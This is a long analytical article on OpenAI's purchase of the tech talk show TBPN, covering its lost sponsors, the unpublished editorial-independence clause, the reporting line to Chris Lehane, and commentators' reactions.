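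The show was also still mixing sponsors with its content in September. It broadcast the 1 September episode from a conference held by CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company on its list of sponsors, and interviewed CrowdStrike's chief executive and president. Two days later Coogan spent several minutes on AI spending data from economists at Ramp, the first sponsor on the list. He then briefly promoted Codex, OpenAI's tool for working with AI agents, introducing it with "let me tell you about" as if it were a sponsor's product. OpenAI was not on the list, and in the transcript Coogan does not mention that it owns the show. Regular viewers would have known, but someone who came across a clip might not.

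### From many payers to one

Losing the sponsors could make the show more independent in some respects, because a program paid for by 29 technology companies has reason to avoid annoying them. In the late March episode, about a week before the sale, Coogan introduced a remark by the head of Fin, one of those sponsors, as coming from a "friend of the show". Without sponsors, he and Hays would have less reason to be nice to people like that, and could criticize Ramp freely.

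OpenAI's ownership poses a larger risk to the show's independence than sponsorship did. If the 29 sponsors paid roughly equal amounts, the show would have lost a little over 3% of the year's revenue when one left in anger, and because it had sold all its space, it could probably have found a replacement. OpenAI can withdraw all of the show's funding at once. The Decoder similarly noted that the company pays the salaries and can replace the staff. OpenAI is also in the news far more than a payroll or login company. Viewers would have missed very little if the show had avoided criticizing Gusto, but OpenAI is one of the main subjects of any daily show about technology.

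The change also affects what Coogan and Hays need to do to keep the show going. They used to have to persuade sponsors to renew each year, which meant holding the attention of the people those sponsors wanted to reach. As the advertising disappears, they have to persuade OpenAI's executives that the show is worth its cost. A large and loyal audience of founders and investors helps their case as long as OpenAI wants one. It might not be enough if OpenAI would rather have the team's time for marketing, or decides while preparing for its stock market listing that a talk show with no revenue is easy to cut.

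In April, TBPN could still have supported itself with advertising, so the hosts had that income to fall back on if they quarreled with their new owner. By September, they had lost about two thirds of their sponsors. If OpenAI stopped paying, they would have to win back many of those sponsors or find new ones while still producing three hours of television a day.

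## The promise of editorial independence and the reporting line to Chris Lehane

With most of their sponsors gone, Coogan and Hays depend on OpenAI for the future of their show. Their main protection is a clause in the acquisition contract. People on both sides of the deal have described the clause, but neither side has published it.

### What the promise covers

In Simo's message, OpenAI promised TBPN control of its programming, guests and editorial decisions. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products* (2026), reported that TBPN would also control its production schedule. According to Gold and Stelter, Abruscato wrote on X that TBPN would control its branding too. Control of the schedule is useful because an owner could otherwise cut the show to an hour, or air it too rarely to build a regular audience, without touching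 its content.

Control over guests has limited value because guests can decline, and no contract with OpenAI could prevent that. Axios pointed out on the day of the sale that executives at competing companies might stop coming on the show, which could leave the hosts talking mostly to OpenAI's partners and investors.

Lehane told Semafor that the commitment was "built into the agreement", and Fortune (2026) reported that the hosts also described it as a clause in the deal. A contract is stronger than Altman's assurance, reported by TheWrap, that the hosts would "completely maintain their independence", because it still binds OpenAI after the executives who signed it have left. Simo, who announced this agreement, was gone within months.

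Coogan gave the broadest description of the arrangement in July, when he told Newcomer Pod that under the "big editorial independence clause" OpenAI "can't tell us anything". Taken literally, this would stop Lehane from even suggesting a topic. But Coogan was speaking off the cuff, and a lawyer would probably have drafted something narrower.

The clause is reportedly called the Editorial Independence Covenant. "Covenant" is the ordinary legal word for a promise in a purchase agreement to do or not do something, but Malik, in *Why OpenAI bought TBPN* (2026), treated the name as a warning sign because he thought OpenAI had needed to invent a phrase. He also complained that the press release mentioned editorial independence four times. The announcement on OpenAI's website uses the phrase "editorial independence" only once and does not mention a covenant, so he was either reading another document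 or exaggerating.

### What OpenAI and TBPN have not disclosed

Neither company has said how long the promise of editorial independence lasts. A buyer's promises about how it will run a business often expire after a few years, for instance once the sellers can earn no more of the purchase price. If this promise has an end date, Coogan and Hays could lose their protection without viewers noticing.

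It is also unclear who can enforce the promise. A purchase agreement is a contract between the buyer and the sellers, so the hosts, as the main sellers, can presumably hold OpenAI to it. TBPN itself could hardly sue, because OpenAI owns it, and viewers and junior staff probably have no rights under the contract. The protection therefore seems to depend on whether the two hosts would take legal action against OpenAI, their employer. They could also agree with OpenAI to change or drop the clause, and might not have to tell the audience.

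Even if the hosts won such a case, they might not gain much. If Lehane ordered them to drop a segment and a court found that this broke the contract, they would have trouble proving that they had lost money, since OpenAI would have paid them the same either way. The clause would be much stronger if a breach triggered a fixed penalty or let them buy the show back, but no one has reported a term like this.

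The biggest gap is that none of the public descriptions covers budget, hiring or dismissal. The hosts could argue that choosing a producer is an editorial decision, while OpenAI could call it a personnel matter. In California, where the hosts work, an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason unless a contract or a specific law prevents it. OpenAI also has not announced any arrangement that would limit the owner's power over a decision, such as requiring independent trustees to approve an editor's dismissal.

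### Who Chris Lehane is

Lehane has spent his career in politics and in companies' fights with regulators. According to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, he worked in the Clinton White House, where he coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" and tried to discredit the president's investigators during the Monica Lewinsky scandal. He later helped Airbnb resist local housing rules and set up Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry (a super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Malik wrote that Fairshake spent hundreds of millions of dollars against anti-crypto candidates in 2024.

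Lehane first advised Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. He joined the company early the next year as vice president of public works, and by August 2024 he was running global policy.

Most outlets, including Axios, now call Lehane chief global affairs officer. Net Influencer calls him "Chief Political and Policy Officer", and The Decoder calls him head of communications. The Decoder was probably wrong, because OpenAI had no communications chief at the time. TheWrap's *The Media Front* also placed the show under communications and marketing, although Simo had written that it would sit in the Strategy organization. Lapowsky, however, calls another executive, Jason Kwon, chief of strategy. It is not clear who above Lehane would settle an argument between him and the hosts.

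Lehane's team tries to shape the laws that apply to OpenAI. It has opposed some state AI bills and supported others, and Lehane represents the company in meetings with foreign leaders. OpenAI's global affairs staff also publish a weekly newsletter, The Prompt. In 2026 they began using it to endorse legislation, starting with a children's online safety bill. Reletter's directory page for the newsletter lists other issues on a federal AI safety authority and on OpenAI's preparations for the 2026 elections. Outside the company, Lehane helped create Leading the Future, a super PAC that raised $125 million in 2025 and ran attack ads against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of a New York AI safety bill.

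Coogan and Hays mostly avoid politics, but their show overlaps with Lehane's work more than this suggests. Before the sale, Hays criticized OpenAI most harshly over whether the government should guarantee loans for AI chips. Lehane's team writes about public policy on computing power, for example in an issue of The Prompt titled "A Call for Strategic Compute Capacity". If Hays did a similar segment now, he could easily end up criticizing his own boss's work.

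OpenAI's economic researchers are a rough precedent, since they too were supposed to reach their own conclusions while working for the company. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left over concerns that the team was being stifled and becoming an advocacy arm, according to a WIRED report that Lapowsky cites. OpenAI defended the team's "rigorous analysis". Lapowsky does not show that Lehane was responsible, although a former employee told her that his growing influence contributed to some safety-focused staff leaving.

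Her profile is generally critical, and its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has also funded one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed. But she includes people who admire Lehane and reports OpenAI's position that its lawyers, not Lehane, handled the subpoenas.

Malik concluded from the reporting line that the promise was empty: "You don't put an editorially independent media property under your political operative." This goes a little too far, because somebody at OpenAI had to approve the show's spending, and any executive would prefer good coverage to bad. But a finance executive would mostly worry about the show's cost, while Lehane's success depends on what influential people think of OpenAI. That gives him more reason than almost any of his colleagues to care about what the hosts say.

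The Decoder argued that an outlet cannot be independent if it reports to a company's communications department. Correcting Lehane's title does not answer this objection, because a political department has much the same interest in favorable coverage, and Lehane's is also concerned with laws and elections.

### The hosts' second job

Coogan told Newcomer Pod that he and Hays go off the air at two o'clock and are then available to anyone at OpenAI who wants marketing advice. By July they were working mostly on Codex and on sales to large companies, because those were the people they were already talking to. They also run ads for Codex during the show, and Coogan thought helping OpenAI win these customers could completely justify the purchase.

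On the day of the sale he had described his loyalties differently. "The American AI industry is the most important thing," he said, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI acquires TBPN in deal that preserves editorial independence* (2026), an automated summary of the episode. He added that at Founders Fund he had never treated another investor's success as a loss for his own firm. That view may be easy for an investor to hold, since investors can often buy into several good companies. It is harder to maintain when selling Codex, because a company that picks Anthropic's coding product may not need OpenAI's.

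If Anthropic released a coding model that was clearly better than Codex, Coogan and Hays would owe their viewers, many of whom buy this kind of software, a frank comparison on the show. Later that day, they might be helping OpenAI persuade the same people to stay with Codex. A clause against interference would not prevent this conflict, since nobody at OpenAI would have interfered.

Newspapers usually deal with this conflict by keeping the people who sell advertising apart from the people who write the news. TBPN is too small to do that, and OpenAI wanted marketing help from the hosts themselves. Abram Brown of The Information called this a "dual role" and suggested the hosts might end up coaching Altman before his television appearances. Coogan said this was not a priority and that any such advice probably reached OpenAI through the show. He cited a piece on Steve Jobs that people inside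 the company had read.

He also has a reasonable reply to the broader complaint. He and Hays had always given sponsors marketing advice as part of their annual deals, so they were already advising companies they discussed on air. But they had 29 sponsors just before the sale, none of which employed them. OpenAI is a much larger client, and they have to talk about it nearly every day.

The afternoon work also gives the hosts information they cannot share. Coogan told Newcomer Pod that he could not discuss everything they were working on for OpenAI. When he speculates on air about OpenAI's next product, viewers cannot tell whether he is guessing or avoiding something he heard in a meeting.

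OpenAI has also used the show itself as marketing material. In May, its training site, OpenAI Academy, posted *On the air with AI* (2026), a behind-the-scenes session about TBPN. One of the speakers, Evan Hirsch, works on getting news organizations to adopt OpenAI's technology. This need not affect what Coogan and Hays say on air, but a commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that branded content and advertising, the usual ways for a company to profit from such a small audience, make editorial independence hard to sustain.

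### Why OpenAI might keep its word

As Simo and Lehane both suggested, OpenAI has a selfish reason to leave the hosts alone, because obvious control could ruin what it paid for. The Fortune commentary argued that OpenAI had bought influence and distribution together, and that separating them would destroy the value. Margaret O'Mara, the historian interviewed in the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, called the arrangement a "double edged sword", because people may take a show less seriously once they see it as public relations.

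For this to restrain OpenAI, viewers would have to notice the control and care enough to leave. They would probably notice a crude order, because many work in the industry, they can compare the show with its earlier episodes, and one of its ten or so staff might well talk. But they might not leave. They already knew that TBPN was friendly to technology companies, and a founder who wanted news of SpaceX or a rival's funding round could still get it from a show that went easy on OpenAI.

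Coogan cited the return of some sponsors as evidence that the arrangement was working. He told Newcomer Pod that the show stopped running ads when OpenAI bought it so that sponsors could reconsider, and that about ten came back after he and Hays had had time to show that they could still say what they liked. The ten sponsors on TBPN's September list were therefore probably returning customers rather than the last of the old contracts. He also said that the show was still profitable, which would make it harder for OpenAI to justify cancelling it to save money. But sponsors mainly buy access to viewers, so a company like Ramp can be happy with the audience without having checked how the hosts treat OpenAI.

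On the day of the sale, Coogan told viewers, "We can say whatever we want because we're live," Axios reported. A live broadcast makes it nearly impossible for Lehane to approve each sentence in advance, and he could not take back a remark thousands of people had already heard.

However, the live format protects the hosts' freedom to speak only while they are on air. They choose their subjects and most of their guests beforehand, and OpenAI could put pressure on them then or after the show. The staff also decide afterwards which moments become clips, so an awkward exchange about OpenAI could go out live and never circulate on X.

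### Why the hosts might hold back anyway

The Decoder based its case against the promise on OpenAI's power as an employer. That power matters less for Coogan and Hays than for most employees, because they have already sold their company for a reported nine-figure sum and the show would be worth very little without them. If they quit over interference, it would also be very embarrassing for OpenAI.

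The hosts' freedom to quit depends on terms that are not public, including whether they would lose part of the sale price if they left. California bans most agreements that stop employees from competing with a former employer, but makes an exception for people who sell their business. OpenAI could therefore have asked the hosts to promise not to start a similar show for some years. The producers and bookers are in an even weaker position, because they probably made much less from the sale and need OpenAI's goodwill for their next job inside the company.

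OpenAI might never have to use any of this power, because the hosts might censor themselves, avoiding a subject or softening its treatment without being told to. Coogan and Hays know who employs them, they work with OpenAI's staff in the afternoons, and Coogan has liked Altman for more than a decade. A person in that position can easily and sincerely decide that a story is unfair or not that interesting. No contract can forbid this, because the hosts would be making the kind of free choice that the contract protects.

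Coogan's way of handling the conflict shows how hard its effect on the hosts would be to spot. He said that he and Hays often bring in someone else to discuss OpenAI. During a trial soon after the sale, they invited Mike Isaac of the New York Times, because everyone knew he was independent. This is a sensible precaution, and viewers probably got a better account of the trial. But it could also mean that Hays no longer gives his own opinion of OpenAI, which was the most valuable part of the November episode. An outside guest can make the show's coverage more critical even if the hosts have become less critical themselves.

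In 2025 Hays told Brown that TBPN could raise about $15 million within an hour, "and I believe that it would destroy us". Those investors would have had much less power over the show than OpenAI, which owns all of it. Hays may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as the promise of editorial independence or simply the price. But his earlier view makes it hard to dismiss the worry about OpenAI's influence as one that only hostile journalists would have.

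### A week on a scandal at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing several AI safety researchers, whom it accused of a breach of trust. The researchers said the firings would make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Suppose Coogan and Hays decided to spend the first hour of every show for a week on a case like this.

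Under the terms OpenAI has described, they could start on Monday without asking anyone. They would probably not uncover much themselves, because TBPN does not do reporting, as TheWrap noted. They could still go through other outlets' articles on air, as they did with the loan guarantees, and invite the dismissed researchers. OpenAI's executives could refuse to appear, and the researchers might have confidentiality agreements of their own.

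If Lehane then told the hosts to stop, he would be breaking the promise as everyone has described it, but companies call journalists to correct mistakes all the time, and he could do the same. The difficult cases are in between. For example, he might say that he respected their independence but that the coverage was upsetting colleagues, or that Friday's marketing meeting would be awkward. Coogan's version of the clause would seem to rule out such a call, but Simo's wording would allow it because the hosts would still be making the decision.

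The company's lawyers might also object. As employees, Coogan and Hays presumably have to keep OpenAI's secrets, so they could not repeat anything they had heard at work about the dismissals, and they might cut a discussion short to avoid saying too much. US securities law also limits what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares to the public, which could give OpenAI a respectable reason to ask a show it owns to be careful. None of the public descriptions explains whether such legal advice can override the hosts.

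Unless someone changed the normal schedule, an ad for Codex could immediately follow a researcher's account of being fired, and it is not clear whether the hosts or OpenAI's marketing staff could pull the ad. After spending an hour criticizing OpenAI, Coogan and Hays would go off the air at two o'clock and be available to help the company.

OpenAI would probably let the week run, because stopping it would attract far more attention than the show. If it wanted to punish the hosts, it could wait a few months and then turn down their budget for broadcasting from Davos, move a producer to another team, or give them so much marketing work that they had little time to prepare. Each decision would have a plausible business explanation. To win a claim under the contract, the hosts would probably have to prove that the real reason was their coverage and that the promise applies to budgets and staff.

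Coogan and Hays might also not plan the week at all. If they gave a story about trouble at OpenAI twenty minutes on Monday and then moved on to a funding round, that could be self-censorship or an ordinary judgment that their viewers had heard enough. To tell which, someone would have to compare how they treated OpenAI over many episodes with how they treated similar trouble at Anthropic or Google.

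## How journalists, analysts and the tech industry reacted

Most commentators responded before they could see how Coogan and Hays would treat OpenAI after the sale. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, posted his first response on the day of the sale. Most of the main critics and defenders had published by 11 April, when TBPN had aired about six episodes since the sale. Their comments are good evidence of how the deal looked to people who knew the industry, but poor evidence of whether the show changed, because there had been little time for it to change.

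Abram Brown of The Information wrote that many journalists criticized the promise of editorial independence, but "from mostly everyone else, the tone was congratulatory." Both groups had a personal interest, since journalists compete with TBPN for guests and attention, while founders and investors had often been on the show or might want to go on it.

### Propaganda, lobbying or soft power

Malik went furthest, comparing TBPN to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, and OpenAI's methods to those of Edward Bernays, an early public relations man who worked for American Tobacco and United Fruit. The Pravda comparison is weak because Malik linked the paper to an argument Lenin made in 1902, ten years before Pravda was founded, and because TBPN's viewers can choose from hundreds of other technology shows and newsletters, including Malik's own. He was more convincing when he compared TBPN to CNBC's morning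 program, which he thought had amplified powerful people instead of challenging them during the first internet boom. If TBPN was already doing the same, OpenAI did not need to change it. Malik, a writer and investor, also congratulated the founders on selling.

The Decoder thought OpenAI was trying to improve the reputation of AI in general more than its own. It called the purchase "lobbying dressed up as journalism" and grouped TBPN with the podcasts of Joe Rogan and Lex Fridman, where technology executives can share their theories without much pushback. If this is right, jokes about OpenAI's mistakes would be weak evidence of the show's independence, because Coogan and Hays could make fun of ChatGPT every week and still help OpenAI by treating AI as good for everyone. The Decoder also wondered whether the deal was just a favor between old friends, but its only evidence was Altman's early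 investment in Coogan's company.

In *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) took Simo's "constructive conversation" to mean one without journalists. He described the deal as part of a wider effort by technology companies to "go direct" with their own blogs and podcasts. He argued that OpenAI had plenty of bad coverage to escape, including coverage of lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for relatives' suicides.

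Futrelle also saw a practical weakness in the plan. Most of TBPN's audience watches on X, which belongs to Elon Musk, who was then suing Altman and other OpenAI leaders for $134 billion. Musk has reportedly reduced the reach of accounts he dislikes, and Futrelle thought he might do the same to TBPN. In a story from CNN (2026), Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information, said that Musk "has X" and Altman now "has TBPN". TBPN's reliance on Musk's platform complicates that comparison.

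Two technology YouTubers, Theo Browne and Ben Davis, also suspected a political motive when they discussed the sale that afternoon on Members of Technical Staff's *Emergency Pod TBPN Acquired by OpenAI, with Theo Browne and Ben Davis*. Browne said Lehane's job was mostly lobbying. He expected hackers to start using AI against hospitals and local governments within three to nine months, and lawmakers to respond with terrible laws. He guessed that OpenAI wanted officials and voters to understand AI better before then. Davis thought TBPN could make AI less alarming to people like his uncle, a retired consulting executive who was frightened when ChatGPT remembered a question he had asked a week earlier. Both were guessing, and neither explained how a show for industry insiders would reach legislators or Davis's uncle.

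M.G. Siegler, a former TechCrunch writer, rejected the word "propaganda". In *OpenAI's Soft Power Play*, he argued that turning TBPN into a mouthpiece would obviously backfire, and that OpenAI had no need to because the hosts, Coogan and Hays, already covered AI more positively than most outlets did. He called this soft power, meaning influence through attraction instead of orders. He thought Simo sincerely meant to leave the show alone, but expected that if AI began to do undeniable harm to society and the hosts changed their tone, OpenAI would "probably just cut the show loose".

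### Why critics distrusted the contract

OpenAI may have promised not to shut the show down. On the day of the sale, an X account called "rat king" posted what it said were the terms of the contract's "Commitment to Editorial Independence", presumably the clause that Malik knew as the Editorial Independence Covenant. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reproduced the list. According to the list, TBPN would control its programming, guests and schedule, decide on its own outside appearances and commentary, and continue to host a broad range of voices. OpenAI would not control the show's planning documents, give direction on its editorial calendar, or influence its bookings and topics. It would not "materially alter, discontinue, or rebrand" TBPN, and it would have no rights to the hosts' likenesses.

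If the list is accurate, the hosts got more than Simo announced. OpenAI could not cancel the show or influence its topics, which would rule out even a friendly call from Lehane about upsetting colleagues. The likeness term presumably stops OpenAI from using AI-generated versions of Coogan and Hays in its advertisements. But the list has no end date or penalty and does not mention budgets or staff, so OpenAI could still make cuts too small to be called material.

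Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, conceded that the contract "says the right things" but did not believe it would matter. He wrote that a media company reporting to Lehane "is already dead", and that putting it in the Strategy organization made this even clearer. He also distrusted OpenAI's promises in general. Earlier in the post, he discussed a New Yorker investigation of Altman that covered OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it got between 1% and 2%. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made the same point as a joke, asking who could be trusted to stick to the original terms of an arrangement if not Sam Altman.

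The broken pledge is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's announcements, but a weaker reason to doubt this contract. The safety team probably had no way to enforce its promised share of the computers, while Coogan and Hays can presumably sue. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of OpenAI, though he had at least thought about conflicts of interest in his own work. He said he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, which he considered an obviously fantastic investment, to avoid bias and the appearance of it. He compared the new TBPN to state media, but added that state media can still be useful when it is entertaining and well made.

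Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Lehane's super PAC had attacked, wrote that the hosts could always invite him on the show if they wanted to prove their independence from Lehane. One interview would not prove much, since booking a single well-chosen guest is an easy way to look independent. But it would be more awkward for their boss than another joke about ChatGPT.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubted that the deal made sense even if OpenAI's motives were good. He argued that buying an independent outlet is the last thing a company should do if it already likes the outlet's work, because the purchase damages the outlet's credibility. He thought the same problem applied to the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic funds. Mowshowitz partly disagreed, because the institute would not exist without Anthropic and so the public gets something in return for the conflict of interest.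 OpenAI cannot make that argument about TBPN, which was already on the air and making money. Its best answer is that its money will make the show bigger or better.

### The case for a small, powerful audience

Shontell of Fortune gave a reason for the purchase that Simo had not, arguing that live video is among the most trustworthy kinds of media now that AI can fabricate so much else. A live broadcast helps show that Coogan and Hays are real people speaking at that moment, but not whether they are holding something back. Shontell was also much surer that the sale was smart for the founders, whose timing she considered perfect, than for OpenAI, which she said TBPN "could theoretically help".

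Jonathan Hunt defended company-owned media more fully in the Fortune commentary that warned about branded content. He is a vice president at HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software and has bought several media businesses, including The Hustle and My First Million. Hunt (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing* that people subscribe because they trust a voice or a brand, and that this trust can survive a sale. If the owner protects quality, invests in growth and hires people who know how to run media properties, he wrote, "the ownership structure is irrelevant." HubSpot says its outlets are editorially independent, and it makes money from them by turning readers into potential customers for its software.

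Hunt's job depends on this being true, but he has more direct experience of such deals than most of the critics. HubSpot's case is easier, though, because readers of a newsletter about starting a business rarely need its opinion of HubSpot, while TBPN's viewers want to know what its hosts think of OpenAI.

Chris Erwin defended the price in *$100M+ for a Podcast Makes Sense When You Do the Math*. His firm, RockWater, helps to sell media businesses and was advertising three of them in the same newsletter, so he benefits when buyers think such prices are reasonable. He estimated that a top communications chief would cost OpenAI $25 million to $60 million over four years, mostly in shares. He guessed that TBPN had cost about $150 million, at least half of it in shares, leaving $50 million to $75 million in cash. He concluded that the cash cost was about the same as hiring one executive.

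This comparison includes the executive's shares but leaves out TBPN's. Erwin also seems to have included only one year of the executive's cash pay. With both corrections, the executive would cost $40 million to $90 million and TBPN $150 million. TBPN's price is still not absurd for eleven people and a daily show. But as Erwin pointed out, OpenAI can tell a communications chief what to do, and it has promised not to direct the show.

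Other writers doubted that the audience was worth so much. Nick Heer wrote in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Bought a Livestream No One Watches* that he could not imagine many founders and executives having time for three hours of live video a day. Clips can reach busier people, but someone who sees a forty-second clip on X has a much weaker connection to the hosts than Hunt's loyal subscribers have to their newsletters. Browne, who also sells advertising to technology companies, said he knew no one who had bought something because of TBPN. He thought sponsors paid for status, as they would for a billboard beside a Silicon Valley highway.

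Even people who liked the deal disagreed about whether TBPN should grow. In March, Coogan had written on LinkedIn, "If TBPN hits 10M subscribers, something has gone very wrong." Siegler thought staying small made sense for a business selling advertisements to a wealthy niche, but not for one meant to change public opinion. Without a much larger audience, he argued, the hosts would only reach people who already agreed with them. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s TBPN talk show deal adds media muscle to encourage AI discourse* cited a YouGov finding that only 5% of American adults trust AI "a lot", and most of the rest have probably never watched TBPN. The existing audience is better suited to the hosts' work on Codex.

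### A distraction from the business

Gruber objected mainly to the waste. In his headline on the day of the sale, he described OpenAI as "supposedly" tightening its focus on its core products. Five days later, in Daring Fireball's *Om Malik and Ben Thompson on OpenAI Buying TBPN* (2026), he wrote that a confident company would not "blow $150 million on a YouTube show" to keep its press coverage positive. The figure fits the Financial Times' range, but Gruber gave no source for it.

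Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a technology strategy newsletter that many executives read. He wrote that the purchase "makes no sense, which may be par for the course for OpenAI." In a passage that Gruber quoted, he listed what he saw as OpenAI's reversals. The company had opposed advertising and then adopted it, and had been Apple's partner until it brought in Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Meanwhile, Anthropic concentrated on business customers and Google was catching up. Thompson compared OpenAI to Twitter, which in his view stumbled into a huge market and never built a proper business there.

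According to Erwin, Thompson also asked what OpenAI would gain from owning a show that already covered it favorably. That is harder for OpenAI to answer than whether TBPN uses scarce computing power, the question Lehane addressed when he responded to the charge of distraction. The hosts' marketing work is a reasonable answer, especially since by the summer it included corporate sales, where Thompson thought Anthropic was ahead.

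Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC that OpenAI was "kind of chasing vibes a little bit", according to The Times of India's *Sam Altman’s acquisition that has left many wondering*. He wanted it to build things that would give people a reason to choose ChatGPT. But SentiSense's *OpenAI Acquires TBPN, a Tech Talk Show, Amidst Narrative Shift Efforts* notes that he also called the deal a "fairly small bet". Martin Peers of The Information similarly found the purchase confounding but perhaps not crazy. The complaint about focus makes most sense as a criticism of how OpenAI's executives were choosing projects in general, because an eleven-person team in Los Angeles was not going to determine whether the company kept up with Google.

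### Whether the show had any independence to lose

Some of the show's harshest critics were the least worried about the sale. Patrick Redford wrote in Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI* that nothing would have to change, because TBPN had always been indistinguishable from marketing. He found Coogan and Hays knowledgeable and funny but thought their irreverence was only a style. "What good is independence to a hype man?" he asked. A commentator in CNN's story could not imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI but did not mind, because there was a place for "techies to talk with other techies". Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, joked about Lehane's involvement but added that TBPN had never been particularly critical.

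Elizabeth Spiers's remark to NPR about the hosts' faith in Silicon Valley comes close to this view. But she was describing an outlook, and people can sincerely believe that technology is good for society while criticizing a particular company's finances. Hays did so in November 2025, when he doubted OpenAI's numbers in front of investors. Redford is right that TBPN had little adversarial reporting to lose, but his argument does not account for Hays's willingness to criticize OpenAI.

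Browne made a friendlier version of Redford's argument, saying there was no reason to worry about bias because neither host had ever shared a meaningful opinion. The other two people on the podcast could not think of one either. Browne was wrong, because Hays had given plenty of opinions in November, but if three people who follow technology for a living did not remember any, his criticism had probably not made much of an impression.

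Redford also saw a danger that doesn't fit well with his claim that nothing would change. He thought OpenAI's money could help TBPN get more interviews, cover more subjects and spread optimism about AI much more widely. Even if the hosts say nothing different, a friendly show matters more with several million viewers than with 70,000.

Hunt wrote that audiences don't care "who signs the checks". This contradicts the historian Margaret O'Mara's warning, in the report carried by Michigan Public, that the show could lose its credibility if it looks like a company organ. Both could be partly right. Erwin suggested that viewers might discount what TBPN says about AI, and they could still watch it for other news. Viewing figures would not show this, and OpenAI might keep the audience but lose the credibility it paid for.

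### Podcasters and founders

The host of Members of Technical Staff opened his emergency episode by congratulating "John and Jordi" and saying they deserved all their success. He had done some work with TBPN and said Coogan texted him encouragement every month. He thought their likability explained why the backlash was so mild, and Brown said much the same in The Information. Their likability may also have made some people less willing to criticize them in public.

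Browne and Davis saw the sale as relief from the miserable job of managing sponsors. Davis said this took about 90% of his time on Browne's channel, and Browne, who also runs a software company, said it took more than half of the hours he spent on content. They thought TBPN had it worse because it depended on the news, so a few quiet weeks could shrink its audience just as sponsors were deciding whether to renew. Browne had heard of companies paying up to $1 million for a logo on the set, which he considered unsustainable. He said he would end such worries at the press of a button if he could.

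The two had an interest in stressing how hard sponsorship is, because they were starting an agency to handle it for other creators. Browne's pessimism about TBPN's prices is also hard to reconcile with Coogan's later statement that about ten sponsors chose to come back. But their account helps explain why the hosts might sell a profitable show with a full year of advertising already booked, since strong ad sales one year did not guarantee them the next.

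They were also more perceptive about bias than many of the journalists. Davis said he liked OpenAI because it was pleasant to deal with, disliked Anthropic because it wasn't, and naturally judged their new models accordingly, although neither company paid him. He expected the hosts to develop a stronger version of this preference. Browne predicted that when TBPN skipped a controversy about OpenAI, people would say someone had paid the hosts to stay quiet, but he thought the hosts would no longer want to talk about it. He meant this as a defense of them, though it also describes self-censorship well.

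Some people in the industry disliked the deal. An X user called Tenobrus was happy for the team but thought the deal "sucks pretty bad for everyone else", arguing that the public gains nothing when AI companies own the journalists who cover them. Will Brown, another X user whom the podcast quoted, trusted the hosts to stay independent and was more upset about losing the ads, which he considered central to the show's character.

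### Imitators and other purchases

The size of the sale led people to expect more shows like TBPN. *Get ready for a wave of TBPN clones* predicted livestreams for advertising, politics and entertainment as well as technology, but questioned how long they would last and how much money they would make. Shontell compared the sale to AOL's $315 million purchase of the Huffington Post, which she said had convinced investors that digital media could be a serious business.

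Technology companies were already buying media before OpenAI did. Plaid, which connects banks to financial apps and was one of TBPN's sponsors, bought the publication This Week in Fintech in March, Axios reported. HubSpot had added Starter Story, which covers how founders built their businesses, to its earlier purchases. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was offering the startups it funds a ready-made media operation, according to Futrelle. TBPN's sale was much more prominent than the other deals and may have raised sellers' asking prices. Erwin wondered whether OpenAI would buy more, perhaps a publication for developers, one about policy, or a version of TBPN in another country.

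Another show could copy TBPN's format more easily than it could repeat the sale. Coogan and Hays had a rare run of famous guests, and Coogan had known OpenAI's chief executive for thirteen years. Few other companies have both as much money as OpenAI and as much trouble with public opinion. Malik told a reader who wondered about a bidding war that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had been the only bidder.

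Reacting to the deal, the writer Jasmine Sun said she had chosen to write on Substack and for established publications instead of joining a technology company, because very few people understand AI and can also write about it independently. Further purchases like this one would leave fewer such people. They could also influence shows that are never sold, since the founder of a new show who hopes for an offer from an AI company has a reason to cover all AI companies favorably.

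## What the show has done under OpenAI's ownership

By December 2026 Coogan and Hays had been making TBPN as OpenAI employees for eight months. The best record covers only two of those months, from 13 July to 11 September, when they put out 32 full episodes with guest lists and chapter times. Transcripts exist for a few of these episodes. Much less evidence is available for the spring, and almost none for the autumn apart from one magazine article.

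### Guests from rival companies

In April, Axios asked whether executives at competing companies would still give TBPN interviews. None of the guests Coogan and Hays named that summer was recognizably a current employee of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The closest was Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI but now runs a startup called River AI.

The hosts still talked about these companies a great deal, but without anyone from Google or Meta taking part. They spent 21 minutes on 5 August on the shake-up at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and 25 minutes on 10 August on Mark Zuckerberg's plans for AI.

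Only two guests in 32 episodes came from OpenAI, and Altman and Simo had both been on the show before the sale. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came on 8 September to discuss the company's new model, Astra, and its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. Coogan and Hays also released his interview separately. Three days later they talked to Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI intern who had connected Codex to a cheap robotic arm that could paint.

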